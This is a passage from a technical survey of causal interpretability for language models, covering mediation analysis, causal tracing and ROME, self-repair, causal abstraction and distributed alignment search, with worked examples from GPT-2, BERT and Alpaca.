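We can also start from the other end. With $X = 1$, setting $Z$ back to 0 lowers $Y$ from 4 to 1, so removing the mediator's value costs 3, although adding it to the run with $X = 0$ gained only 1. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call the larger figure the *total* indirect effect and the smaller one the *pure* indirect effect. The same distinction applies to direct effects, and a sum that pairs one of each kind always comes out right:

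$$
4 = \underbrace{1}_{\text{pure direct}} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{total indirect}} = \underbrace{3}_{\text{total direct}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{pure indirect}} .
$$

So the share of the effect that $Z$ mediates depends on which run we start from, and here it is either 25% or 75%.

### Testing a person twice, and running a network twice

To measure the drug's natural direct effect on a patient, we have to give her the drug along with the amount of aspirin she would have taken without it. But we can only learn that amount by not giving her the drug.

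Averaging over many patients does not solve this. Suppose half of all patients take aspirin when they don't take the drug, and all patients take aspirin when they do. Nobody recovers without the drug, and the drug works only in half of the patients and only when they also take aspirin. In one population, the patients who take aspirin even without the drug are exactly those in whom the drug can work, so half of all patients would recover if they took the drug but kept their usual aspirin habits. In another population, the usual aspirin takers are the other half, and nobody would recover. The natural direct effect is 0.5 in the first population and 0 in the second, yet any trial that assigns drug and aspirin to separate groups gives the same results in both.

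Pearl assumes that the aspirin a patient would take without the drug is independent of how she would respond to the drug at any given dose of aspirin, at least among patients alike in certain measured respects. With no such measurements, the assumption gives 0.25 here, which is wrong for both populations. Trials can't check it, because it connects a patient's behaviour in one possible world with her health in another. According to *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025), the data determine natural effects only under this cross-world assumption or other assumptions, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still describes cross-world assumptions as controversial. Robins and colleagues prefer to split the treatment into components. If one ingredient treats the disease and another causes the headaches, a future trial can give patients the first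 without the second.

For a network the problem disappears. We can run a prompt with $x^*$ and with $x$, store the value of $Z$ from each run, and then run it again with $X$ from one and $Z$ from the other. An interchange intervention does exactly this. With $x^*$ as the base input and $x$ as the source input, it gives the pure indirect effect for that pair of inputs. With the two inputs exchanged, it gives the cost of removing the mediator's value, which is the total indirect effect. (The next section treats mediation as a special case of causal abstraction.)

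The result is exact for whatever $Z$ someone has chosen, even if that is a direction that encodes formality as well as gender.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced this approach to the study of language models. They used OpenAI's GPT-2 in several sizes, with prompts such as "The nurse said that". Their measure of bias was the ratio

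$$
y = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical pronoun})}{p(\text{stereotypical pronoun})} .
$$

After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio $y$ was about 0.14. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ rose to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in $y$, here $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93. For professions with a male stereotype, such as "doctor", they substituted "woman". They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights.

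This total effect reflects more than stereotyping. A model with no stereotype about nurses might give both pronouns the same probability, a ratio of 1. Replacing "nurse" with "man" could still raise that ratio to 13.1, a total effect of about 12. A part of the network that mediates the effect may therefore encode only that "man" goes with "he".

They first examined neurons at the profession word as mediators. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it has for "man". In GPT-2 small, changing a well-chosen 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as changing all of them. Of the chosen neurons, 57% were in the embedding layer, which gives each word its starting vector, or in the first layer after it. Their location doesn't surprise me much, since replacing a word's whole starting vector is the same as replacing the word.

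Attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, are more informative. Here the prompts were like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect passed through each head's attention from the pronoun to earlier words. They then selected heads one at a time, always adding the one that most increased the joint effect. Ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small were enough to match the effect of all of them, and the first six selected came from layers 4 and 5 of 12. One of the heads with the largest effects attended directly to the stereotypical candidate for the pronoun.

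Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect while others increased it, so a small group can match the effect of all the heads together.

The heads also worked fairly independently. The sum of their separate indirect effects was within about 11% of their joint effect, and direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which was far from guaranteed in a nonlinear network. By contrast, the separate effects of neurons in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues describe this as synergy between neurons and report that their findings are robust to the choice of measure. Still, measuring effects as a ratio makes some synergy inevitable. If two changes each multiply $y$ by 10, their separate effects sum to 18, but their joint effect is 99.

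### Tracing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied mediation analysis to facts. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find out which of its vectors matter for this, they ran the prompt three times, a procedure they call causal tracing:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers store every vector.
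2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but set a single vector, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. The later layers then run as usual.

The total effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run minus that in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a vector is how much restoring it in the corrupted run raises that probability. Over 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

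The indirect effects of different vectors overlap, so the first two figures don't mean that nearly half of the fact is in that vector. In a chain where $X$ affects $Z_1$, $Z_1$ affects $Z_2$, and $Z_2$ affects $Y$, each mediator can transmit 100% of the effect.

Meng and colleagues also tested particular paths by restoring a vector at the subject's last token while freezing the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring those in higher layers still worked. Freezing the attention outputs instead made no comparable difference. Pearl's theory includes such path-specific effects, defined by giving some equations a variable's new value and others its old one.

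From these results Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. They tested this by changing weights instead of activations. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value $v$ when it receives a key $k$. To store a new fact, it replaces $W$ by

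$$
\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},
$$

where $k_*$ represents the subject, $v_*$ is a vector that makes the model give the new answer, and $C$ summarises the keys of ordinary text. Multiplying out shows that $\hat W k_* = v_*$, and the use of $C$ keeps the disturbance to other keys small. On a benchmark of factual questions, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

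### Where a fact is, and where one can change it

The success of the edits seemed to confirm the tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time, using GPT-J, an open 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts it knew. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect.

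Edits did not succeed more when the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the explanation has little to do with where facts are stored. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and a multi-layer version of ROME, and they varied the task: erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model produce it from a noisy subject. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more to explain, but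 tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most, though still very little, with the noisy subject, the task most like tracing.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. For example, let $Y = Z_1 + Z_2$, with $Z_1 = X$ and $Z_2 = 0$. Tracing from $X = 0$ to $X = 1$ finds the whole effect in $Z_1$ and none in $Z_2$. But to make the output 5 when $X = 1$, we can set $Z_2 := 4$, which works as well as changing $Z_1$. A successful edit at some location is therefore poor evidence that the network normally uses that location, and a failed edit would not refute a good trace.

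These experiments are old, and their models are small by current standards. Hase and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently, but the logical point does not depend on size. In *Position* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list a mismatch between claim and evidence that is still common. Researchers call a set of components a "key mediator" when they have shown only that disabling it changes behaviour on the tested prompts. This leaves open whether disabling other sets would do the same.

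### Redundant causes

Mediation analysis is hardest when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Let $Z_1 = X$, $Z_2 = X$ and $Y = \max(Z_1, Z_2)$. When $X = 1$, both mediators and the output are 1. If we set only $Z_1$ to 0, the output stays at 1 because $Z_2$ is still 1, and the same holds if we set only $Z_2$ to 0. Someone who tested the mediators one at a time this way would conclude that neither matters.

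Copying gives the opposite result. If we run the network with $X = 0$ and set $Z_1$ to 1, the output changes from 0 to 1, so the indirect effect through $Z_1$ is as large as the total effect. The direct effect, which bypasses $Z_1$, is also 1 because it includes the path through $Z_2$, so the two effects sum to 2 although the total effect is 1.

With $Y = \min(Z_1, Z_2)$ the pattern reverses:

| Test of $Z_1$ | $Y = \max(Z_1, Z_2)$ | $Y = \min(Z_1, Z_2)$ |
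|---|---|---|
| Copy $Z_1 = 1$ into the run with $X = 0$ | 0 becomes 1 | stays 0 |
| Copy $Z_1 = 0$ into the run with $X = 1$ | stays 1 | 1 becomes 0 |

The first row tests whether $Z_1 = 1$ is sufficient for the output 1 when everything else comes from the run with $X = 0$. The second tests whether $Z_1 = 1$ is necessary for the output 1 when everything else comes from the run with $X = 1$. These are again the pure and total indirect effects. Causal tracing copies clean vectors into a corrupted run, so it tests sufficiency. Erasure, as in amnesic probing, removes information from an ordinary run, so it tests necessity. As the table shows, neither result implies the other.

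Sufficiency and necessity also depend on what the rest of the network is doing. In causal tracing, the noise covers only the subject, so the words "is in downtown" remain intact. A restored vector that brings back "Seattle" is sufficient together with those words, but might do nothing in a different sentence. Whether a value appears necessary can depend on whether we replace it with zero, noise or the value from another text, particularly if the network never computes a zero there.

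When researchers swap a concept between two ordinary texts, neither run is corrupted, and one result can show both sufficiency and necessity. If giving a male biography the female value changes "he" to "she", then in that biography the new value was sufficient for "she" and the old one was necessary for "he". Giving a female biography the male value is a separate experiment. If the encoding is redundant, the two swaps can give different results, as in the table.

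Aaron Mueller argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that this kind of redundancy, which philosophers call overdetermination, is a general problem for interpretability. Interpretability methods mostly define a cause as something without which the outcome would have been different, and by that definition neither of two independently sufficient causes counts as a cause. Removing several components together can reveal such causes. In the example, setting $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ both to 0 changes the output to 0. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and a fact might have three or more redundant causes, which would require testing larger sets. Searches that add one component at a time are feasible, but a search that removes single components can discard both members of a redundant pair at the first step.

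### Self-repair

In the example with the maximum, $Z_2$ was active all along. A network may also contain a backup that becomes active only when the first cause fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such backups in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance for the most likely next token in two ways.

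- For the direct effect, they multiplied the layer's output by the model's final matrix, which shows how much that output itself adds to the token's score.
- For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let all later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage by the second measure than by the first. It should have done at least as much, since later layers also lose an input they may need.

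Later layers compensated in two ways. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 in one prompt, attention layer 20 increased its contribution. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that had added 10 points would lower the score by only about 3. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation.

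They illustrate self-repair with an output $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. The backup $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise. For $u = 1$, the intact network computes $1 + 0 = 1$. If we set $x$ to 0, the backup turns on and the output is $0 + 1$, still 1. But if we also freeze $f$ at its original value of 0, the output falls to 0, which shows that the original output came from $x$. Freezing the later parts does not help with the maximum, because its second cause is already 1. Measuring the direct effect can therefore reveal a backup that turns on after the intervention, but not a cause that was redundant from the start.

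It is unclear why a network would learn to repair damage that never occurs in use. An earlier suggestion was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor robustness.

Later layers may thus compensate for an erased concept even when attention does not restore the concept itself, which is another reason to distrust null results in representation surgery. McGrath and colleagues also suggest that more important components may be more robust to removal. The compensation is incomplete, however, so most removals in their model still left a measurable signal.

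### Links that do not form a chain

Mueller's second argument is that causal dependence in networks is not transitive: $Z_1$ can affect $Z_2$, and $Z_2$ can affect $Y$, without $Z_1$ affecting $Y$. For example, let $Z_1 = X$ and $Z_2 = Z_1 + 1$, and let $Y$ be 1 if $Z_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With $X = 1$, setting $Z_1$ to 0 lowers $Z_2$ from 2 to 1, and setting $Z_2$ to 0 lowers $Y$ from 1 to 0. But setting $Z_1$ to 0 and letting $Z_2$ respond leaves $Y$ at 1.

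Part of the trouble is that the second test used $Z_2 = 0$, a value the network doesn't compute for either input. Copying values only from real runs would avoid this mistake, but it doesn't help when a later component cancels an earlier one. For example, let $Z_1 = X$, $Z_2 = -Z_1$ and $Y = Z_1 + Z_2$. Changing $Z_1$ changes $Z_2$, and copying $Z_2$ alone from another run changes $Y$, yet $Y$ is 0 whatever $X$ is. McGrath and colleagues call this pattern erasure (of a contribution, not of a concept) and saw a partial form of it in the late MLP layers.

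Recent work suggests that partial cancellation is normal in many language models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between the two contributions was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. If both contributions are equally long, a value of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers would almost never be that far from perpendicular.

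Patrawala and colleagues also intervened, because correlation between layers does not show that one responds to the other. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the strength of the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The correction cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others. It arises during pretraining and occurs even in ordinary runs, where there is no damage to repair.

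They did not find this correction in two model families, one of which is GPT-2. The early mediation studies used GPT-2, so their picture of a few strong mediators may not carry over to later models, many of which do have the correction. Where it is present, a vector added at one layer may be partly removed after the next, which Patrawala and colleagues suggest is one reason steering often needs such large strengths. To show that an edit at layer 5 affects the output through layer 9, one has to copy the value that layer 9 takes after the edit into an unedited run and see whether the output changes. It isn't enough to show that the edit changes layer 9 and that changing layer 9 changes the output.

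## Causal abstraction: when a network carries out a simpler causal model

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through part of a network, but not what that part represents. To claim that a direction encodes gender, a researcher has to connect a description of the network in terms of vectors and weights to a description of the same network that includes a variable called "gender". Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a connection is justified.

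### Why "changing total cholesterol" has no single effect

Blood contains two main kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Researchers once treated total cholesterol, the sum of the two, as the variable that mattered, and tested diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease and others found the opposite, as Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. The trials could all be right, because one diet may raise total cholesterol by raising HDL and another by raising LDL.

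Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation ambiguous when the value it sets leaves open the values of the underlying causes. They illustrate this with invented numbers:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

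In their population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so about 48% get heart disease. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to "medium" could lower this to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on the diet used. Among people who already have a medium level, the rate is 61%, which matches neither result. A randomised trial wouldn't expose the problem, because it would measure only the effect of its own diet. Its data wouldn't show that another diet with the same target could have the opposite effect.

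Whether a manipulation is ambiguous also depends on which outcome is considered. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for low, medium or high total cholesterol, regardless of the mix of cholesterol types. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease in the example, which depends only on HDL (probability 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low).

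*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that, on one interpretation of interventions, there may be no adequate causal model with only total cholesterol and heart disease, whichever way the arrow points. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) instead puts variables of both kinds into one model and links them by constraints. For example, a temperature in Fahrenheit equals 1.8 times the Celsius figure plus 32 by definition, and no mechanism computes one from the other. A vector's coordinate along a gender direction is also related to the neurons by definition.

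Surgery on a concept can be ambiguous too. In the two-dimensional example, "make the text female" could mean moving the $u$-coordinate from 2 to −1 or to −4. The score for "nurse", which is twice the $v$-coordinate minus the $u$-coordinate, would rise from 0 to 3 in the first case and to 6 in the second. But if the network writes "she" whenever the $u$-coordinate is negative, both edits produce the same pronoun, so "make the text female" has a definite effect on the pronoun even though its effect on the score is ambiguous.

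### Intervening and translating in either order

Rubenstein and colleagues turned this into a general condition. Let $L$ be a detailed causal model and $H$ a simpler one. We need two translations: $\tau$ turns a state of $L$ into a state of $H$, and $\omega$ turns an intervention on $L$ into an intervention on $H$. Write $L_i$ for the state of the detailed model after the intervention $i$. The simpler model is consistent with the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

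$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)} .$$

On the left, we intervene on the detailed model and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and apply it to the simpler model. The two results must be equal. Rubenstein and colleagues state this condition for probability distributions. The version above, for deterministic models, follows Geiger and colleagues in *Causal Abstraction*.

In the first cholesterol example, raising only HDL and raising only LDL both translate into $do(\text{total} = \text{medium})$, so the right side is the same for both. On the left side, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 for one and 0.8 for the other, so no simpler model can satisfy the condition. In the second example, both sides can equal 0.3. But the condition fails again if the simpler model must also predict the disease that depends on HDL alone.

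Rubenstein and colleagues place two further requirements on $\omega$. First, every intervention on the simpler model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that each simpler intervention describes something a person could in principle do. Second, if one intervention on the detailed model extends another by fixing additional variables, its translation must extend the other's translation.

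The condition also depends on which interventions are allowed. If everyone had low HDL and diets changed only LDL, total cholesterol would work as a causal variable. A claim that a network carries out some algorithm is therefore incomplete without a list of the edits it covers.

In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced constructive abstraction, a restriction that makes the theory easier to apply to networks. It requires each variable of the simpler model to have its own cluster of variables in the detailed one. Geiger and colleagues build on this with an alignment map, which assigns each variable of the simpler model a set of neurons and a function that converts their activations into the variable's value. The sets cannot overlap, and they need not include every neuron. Applying the map amounts to dropping the unassigned neurons, merging each set into one variable, and then merging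 values that the simpler model does not distinguish.

### Swapping values in the network and in the algorithm

Researchers test the condition with interchange interventions, in which they swap a value between two runs of the network and make the matching swap in the simpler model. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. On the base input 1, 3, 5, this algorithm computes $1 + 3 = 4$ and then $4 + 5 = 9$. On the source input 4, 5, 6, its first sum is $4 + 5 = 9$. Copying that sum into the base run changes the algorithm's output to $9 + 5 = 14$. If a hidden unit encodes the first sum, copying its activation from the source run into the base run should make the network output 14 too. The earlier adding network had a unit that a probe could read perfectly but that had no effect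 on the output, and that unit would fail this test.

Geiger and colleagues work through a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four shapes in two pairs, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

$$Y_1 = (X_1 = X_2), \qquad Y_2 = (X_3 = X_4), \qquad Z = (Y_1 = Y_2).$$

The researchers built a network by hand that solves the task. It represents each shape by two numbers, and its first hidden layer has four neurons for each pair, which are all zero if the pair matches. If $p$ is the sum of the first four activations and $q$ the sum of the other four, the later layers compute

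$$|p - q| - (1 - \varepsilon)(p + q),$$

with a small positive $\varepsilon$. This is positive exactly when one pair matches and the other doesn't, in which case the answer is "false".

We now swap $Y_2$:

| | First pair | Second pair | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | $p$ | $q$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | true | false | 0 | 1.62 | false |
| Source | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | false | true | 1.58 | 0 | false |
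| Base after the swap | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | true | true | 0 | 0 | true |

In the algorithm, the swap sets $Y_2$ to "true" and changes the answer to "true". In the network, it sets the four neurons for the second pair to zero, which also changes the answer to "true". Neither input produces this answer on its own, so an edit that just made the network repeat the source's answer would fail the test.

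Three values of $q$ can stand for "the second pair doesn't match", namely 1.30, 1.58 and 1.62, depending on the shapes. Similarly, different mixtures of HDL and LDL can give the same total cholesterol. But here all three values lead to the same answer, so setting $Y_2$ to "false" is not ambiguous. Geiger and colleagues checked every swap by computer. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable, and the network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

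Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm every time, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy. For $n$ inputs and one source per swap, this is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's answer after the swap} = \text{algorithm's answer after the swap}\big],$$

where $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If each input serves only as its own source, this is ordinary accuracy. A score of 50% can mean complete failure. If a swap never changes the network's answer, and the algorithm's answer should change half of the time, the two will still agree on the other half.

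A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still fail some of the swaps. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers from three hidden units:

$$y_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = x_1 + x_2, \quad \text{output} = \tfrac12 (y_1 + y_2 + y_3).$$

They simplify it to an algorithm that checks whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$ and then outputs the larger number. This algorithm matches the network on every input, but it is not the abstraction they take it to be. With (5, 4) as the base and (7, 4) as the source, copying $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the source to the base makes the network output $\tfrac12(3 + 0 + 9) = 6$. In the algorithm, the check is true for both inputs, so copying its result changes nothing and the output is 5. An algorithm that does satisfy the condition computes the difference $D = |x_1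 - x_2|$ and outputs $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + D)$, which also gives 6 after the swap. The network finds the larger number by adding half the difference to the average.

### When a subspace edit counts as a hard intervention

So far each variable of the algorithm has had its own neurons. Language models usually spread a concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in encoding many concepts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a two-neuron network how this can hide an algorithm. The network computes "and": its answer is "true" only if both inputs are. With 1 for true and 0 for false,

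$$h_1 = x_1 \cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ, \qquad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8,$$

and the answer is "true" if $O$ is positive. The hidden vector is the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, so both neurons depend on both inputs.

Let the base be (false, true) and the source (true, true). If we copy the first input's value from source to base, the algorithm's answer becomes "true".

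| | Hidden vector | $O$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| Source | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |
| Base, first neuron swapped | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26 | false |
| Base, first rotated coordinate swapped | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

Swapping the first neuron gives the wrong answer. If we rotate the vector back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate and then restore the rotation, we get the right answer. This is the same subspace swap as before, along the direction (0.94, 0.34).

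In the rotated coordinates, the successful edit is a hard intervention because it sets the first coordinate to 1 for every base and leaves the second unchanged. It is not a hard intervention on the neurons themselves, because it doesn't set either neuron to a constant. With (false, false) as the base, the same edit would give (0.94, 0.34) instead of (0.60, 1.28).

It would be too easy to call any edit a hard intervention on some suitably chosen variable. Geiger and colleagues give two properties that a family of edits must have to behave like hard interventions:

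- If two edits target different variables, their order does not matter.
- If two edits target the same variable, the last one wins.

For instance, a program might let us change single digits of a number. Starting from 472, we can set the tens digit to 1 and the units digit to 9 in either order and get 419. If we instead set the tens digit to 1 and then to 5, the second edit replaces the first and we get 452. These edits let us treat the tens digit as a variable even if the original model contains no variable for it.

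Swaps along perpendicular directions have both properties, but swaps along other pairs of directions may not. Take again the vector $(2, 1)$, with gender along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and formality in the first neuron. If we erase gender by plain projection and then set the first neuron to 0, we get $(0, -0.6)$. In the opposite order, we get $(-0.48, 0.36)$. Each time, the second edit partly undoes the first, so gender and formality don't act as separate variables under these edits. They would if each edit moved the vector only in directions that leave the other concept's reading unchanged.

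Steering lacks the second property. Subtracting $1.5u$ twice subtracts $3u$ in total, so the second edit adds to the first instead of replacing it. No change of coordinates can turn steering into a hard intervention.

### Learning the coordinates

In the "and" network we knew the angle. For a language model, nobody knows in advance which rotation of a vector with thousands of entries separates the variables. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns it:

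1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network, and a number $k$ of dimensions that might encode the variable.
2. Draw a base and a source input, and use the algorithm to work out the correct answer $y^*$ after swapping the variable.
3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the two vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ with a matrix $R$, and replace $k$ coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
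4. Rotate the result back, let the rest of the network run, and adjust $R$ to make $y^*$ more probable. The network's own weights stay frozen.
5. Repeat this for many pairs, then measure interchange-intervention accuracy.

The edited vector $h'$ is a subspace swap like the earlier ones, except that $R$ determines the subspace. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{b,\,s} \log p\big(y^*(b, s) \mid h'\big).$$

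The method can align several variables at once, each with its own source input and a subspace perpendicular to the others. Researchers don't need to try every group of neurons, but they still have to supply the algorithm.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied the method to small networks that had learned hierarchical equality. In the first hidden layer, it aligned the two equality variables with an accuracy of up to 1.00. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and replacing the learned rotation with the closest alignment to individual neurons gave 0.73. In the third layer, accuracy was close to 0.50 with every method, so the two variables no longer seem to be represented separately there.

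Even with a perfect score for "the first pair matches", the subspace might contain the two objects themselves, with the comparison happening later. Swapping both objects would also swap whether they match. To check this, the researchers trained a second rotation inside the subspace, looking for a part that encodes only the first object. Its accuracy was 0.50 to 0.51, no better than chance. The network seems to have computed the relation by then and discarded the objects.

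The same check had a different outcome for BERT. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested a copy of BERT fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence entails another, where the sentences differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails its counterpart in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation.

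At layer 9 of 12, swaps of these two variables reached an accuracy of 1.00, which by the usual standard means that BERT has a variable for entailment between words. But this apparent entailment variable held the identities of the two words. When the researchers searched within its subspace for the identity of the first word, they found it with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. For example, one could replace only "taxi" with "vehicle" in the pair "taxi" and "car", after which the first word no longer entails the second. This change would not be possible in a subspace that encoded just "entails" or "does not entail".

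The algorithm with an entailment variable still predicts the swaps correctly, so the abstraction holds, but it is too coarse to show whether BERT has already compared the words at layer 9. The experiment shows that it probably hasn't. Reporting the first result alone as "BERT encodes entailment at layer 9" would have described the wrong stage of the computation. A "gender" subspace that contains a first name and a pronoun could lead to the same mistake.

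All these scores are the best of three training runs, and the researchers measured them on the data they used to learn the rotations. They also tried the method on untrained networks with random weights. It found nothing in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. A large enough network can therefore contain usable directions by chance.

### An algorithm in Alpaca

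Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method so that it also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. They applied it to Alpaca, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and the price of an item. Alpaca had to say yes only if the price fell within the range, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

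They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The last column gives the approximate accuracy when a random rotation replaces the learned one.

| Algorithm's intermediate variables | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
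| The pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two algorithms clearly do better, especially when we take the baselines into account. They aren't rivals, because leaving the upper-limit variable out of the second algorithm gives the first. (Accuracy after swaps can exceed Alpaca's ordinary accuracy, because a swap sometimes replaces a poor internal value with a better one.)

The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker. Wu and colleagues searched mostly at positions from the price onwards, but both limits come before the price in the prompt. Alpaca could encode their midpoint at those earlier positions and retrieve it at later ones through attention. The search can also test only algorithms that someone has proposed, and Wu and colleagues note that a failed search doesn't prove an algorithm absent, since the encoding may be non-linear.

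The positive result is more convincing because it holds on new prompts. A rotation learned for prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars worked equally well for prices between 2.51 and 5.51, with accuracies of 0.94 and 0.95. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered accuracy only to 0.83. Each variable took up 5% to 10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions.

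Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. It reached 69% at best, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). It even found directions that made the random network answer "dog" or "give". But accuracy fell to 0% on every new type of prompt. High accuracy on one dataset can therefore be an accident of the search, which is much less likely for a result that survives such changes. (The next section asks how far this problem extends if the alignment map need not be a rotation.)

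### Comparing the ways to find a direction

Distributed alignment search is only one way to choose what to swap. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia, a family of open models with up to 6.9 billion parameters in these tests. In one task, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method supplies a single direction, and the edit swaps the two sentences' coordinates along it. The researchers measured the effect on a logarithmic scale:

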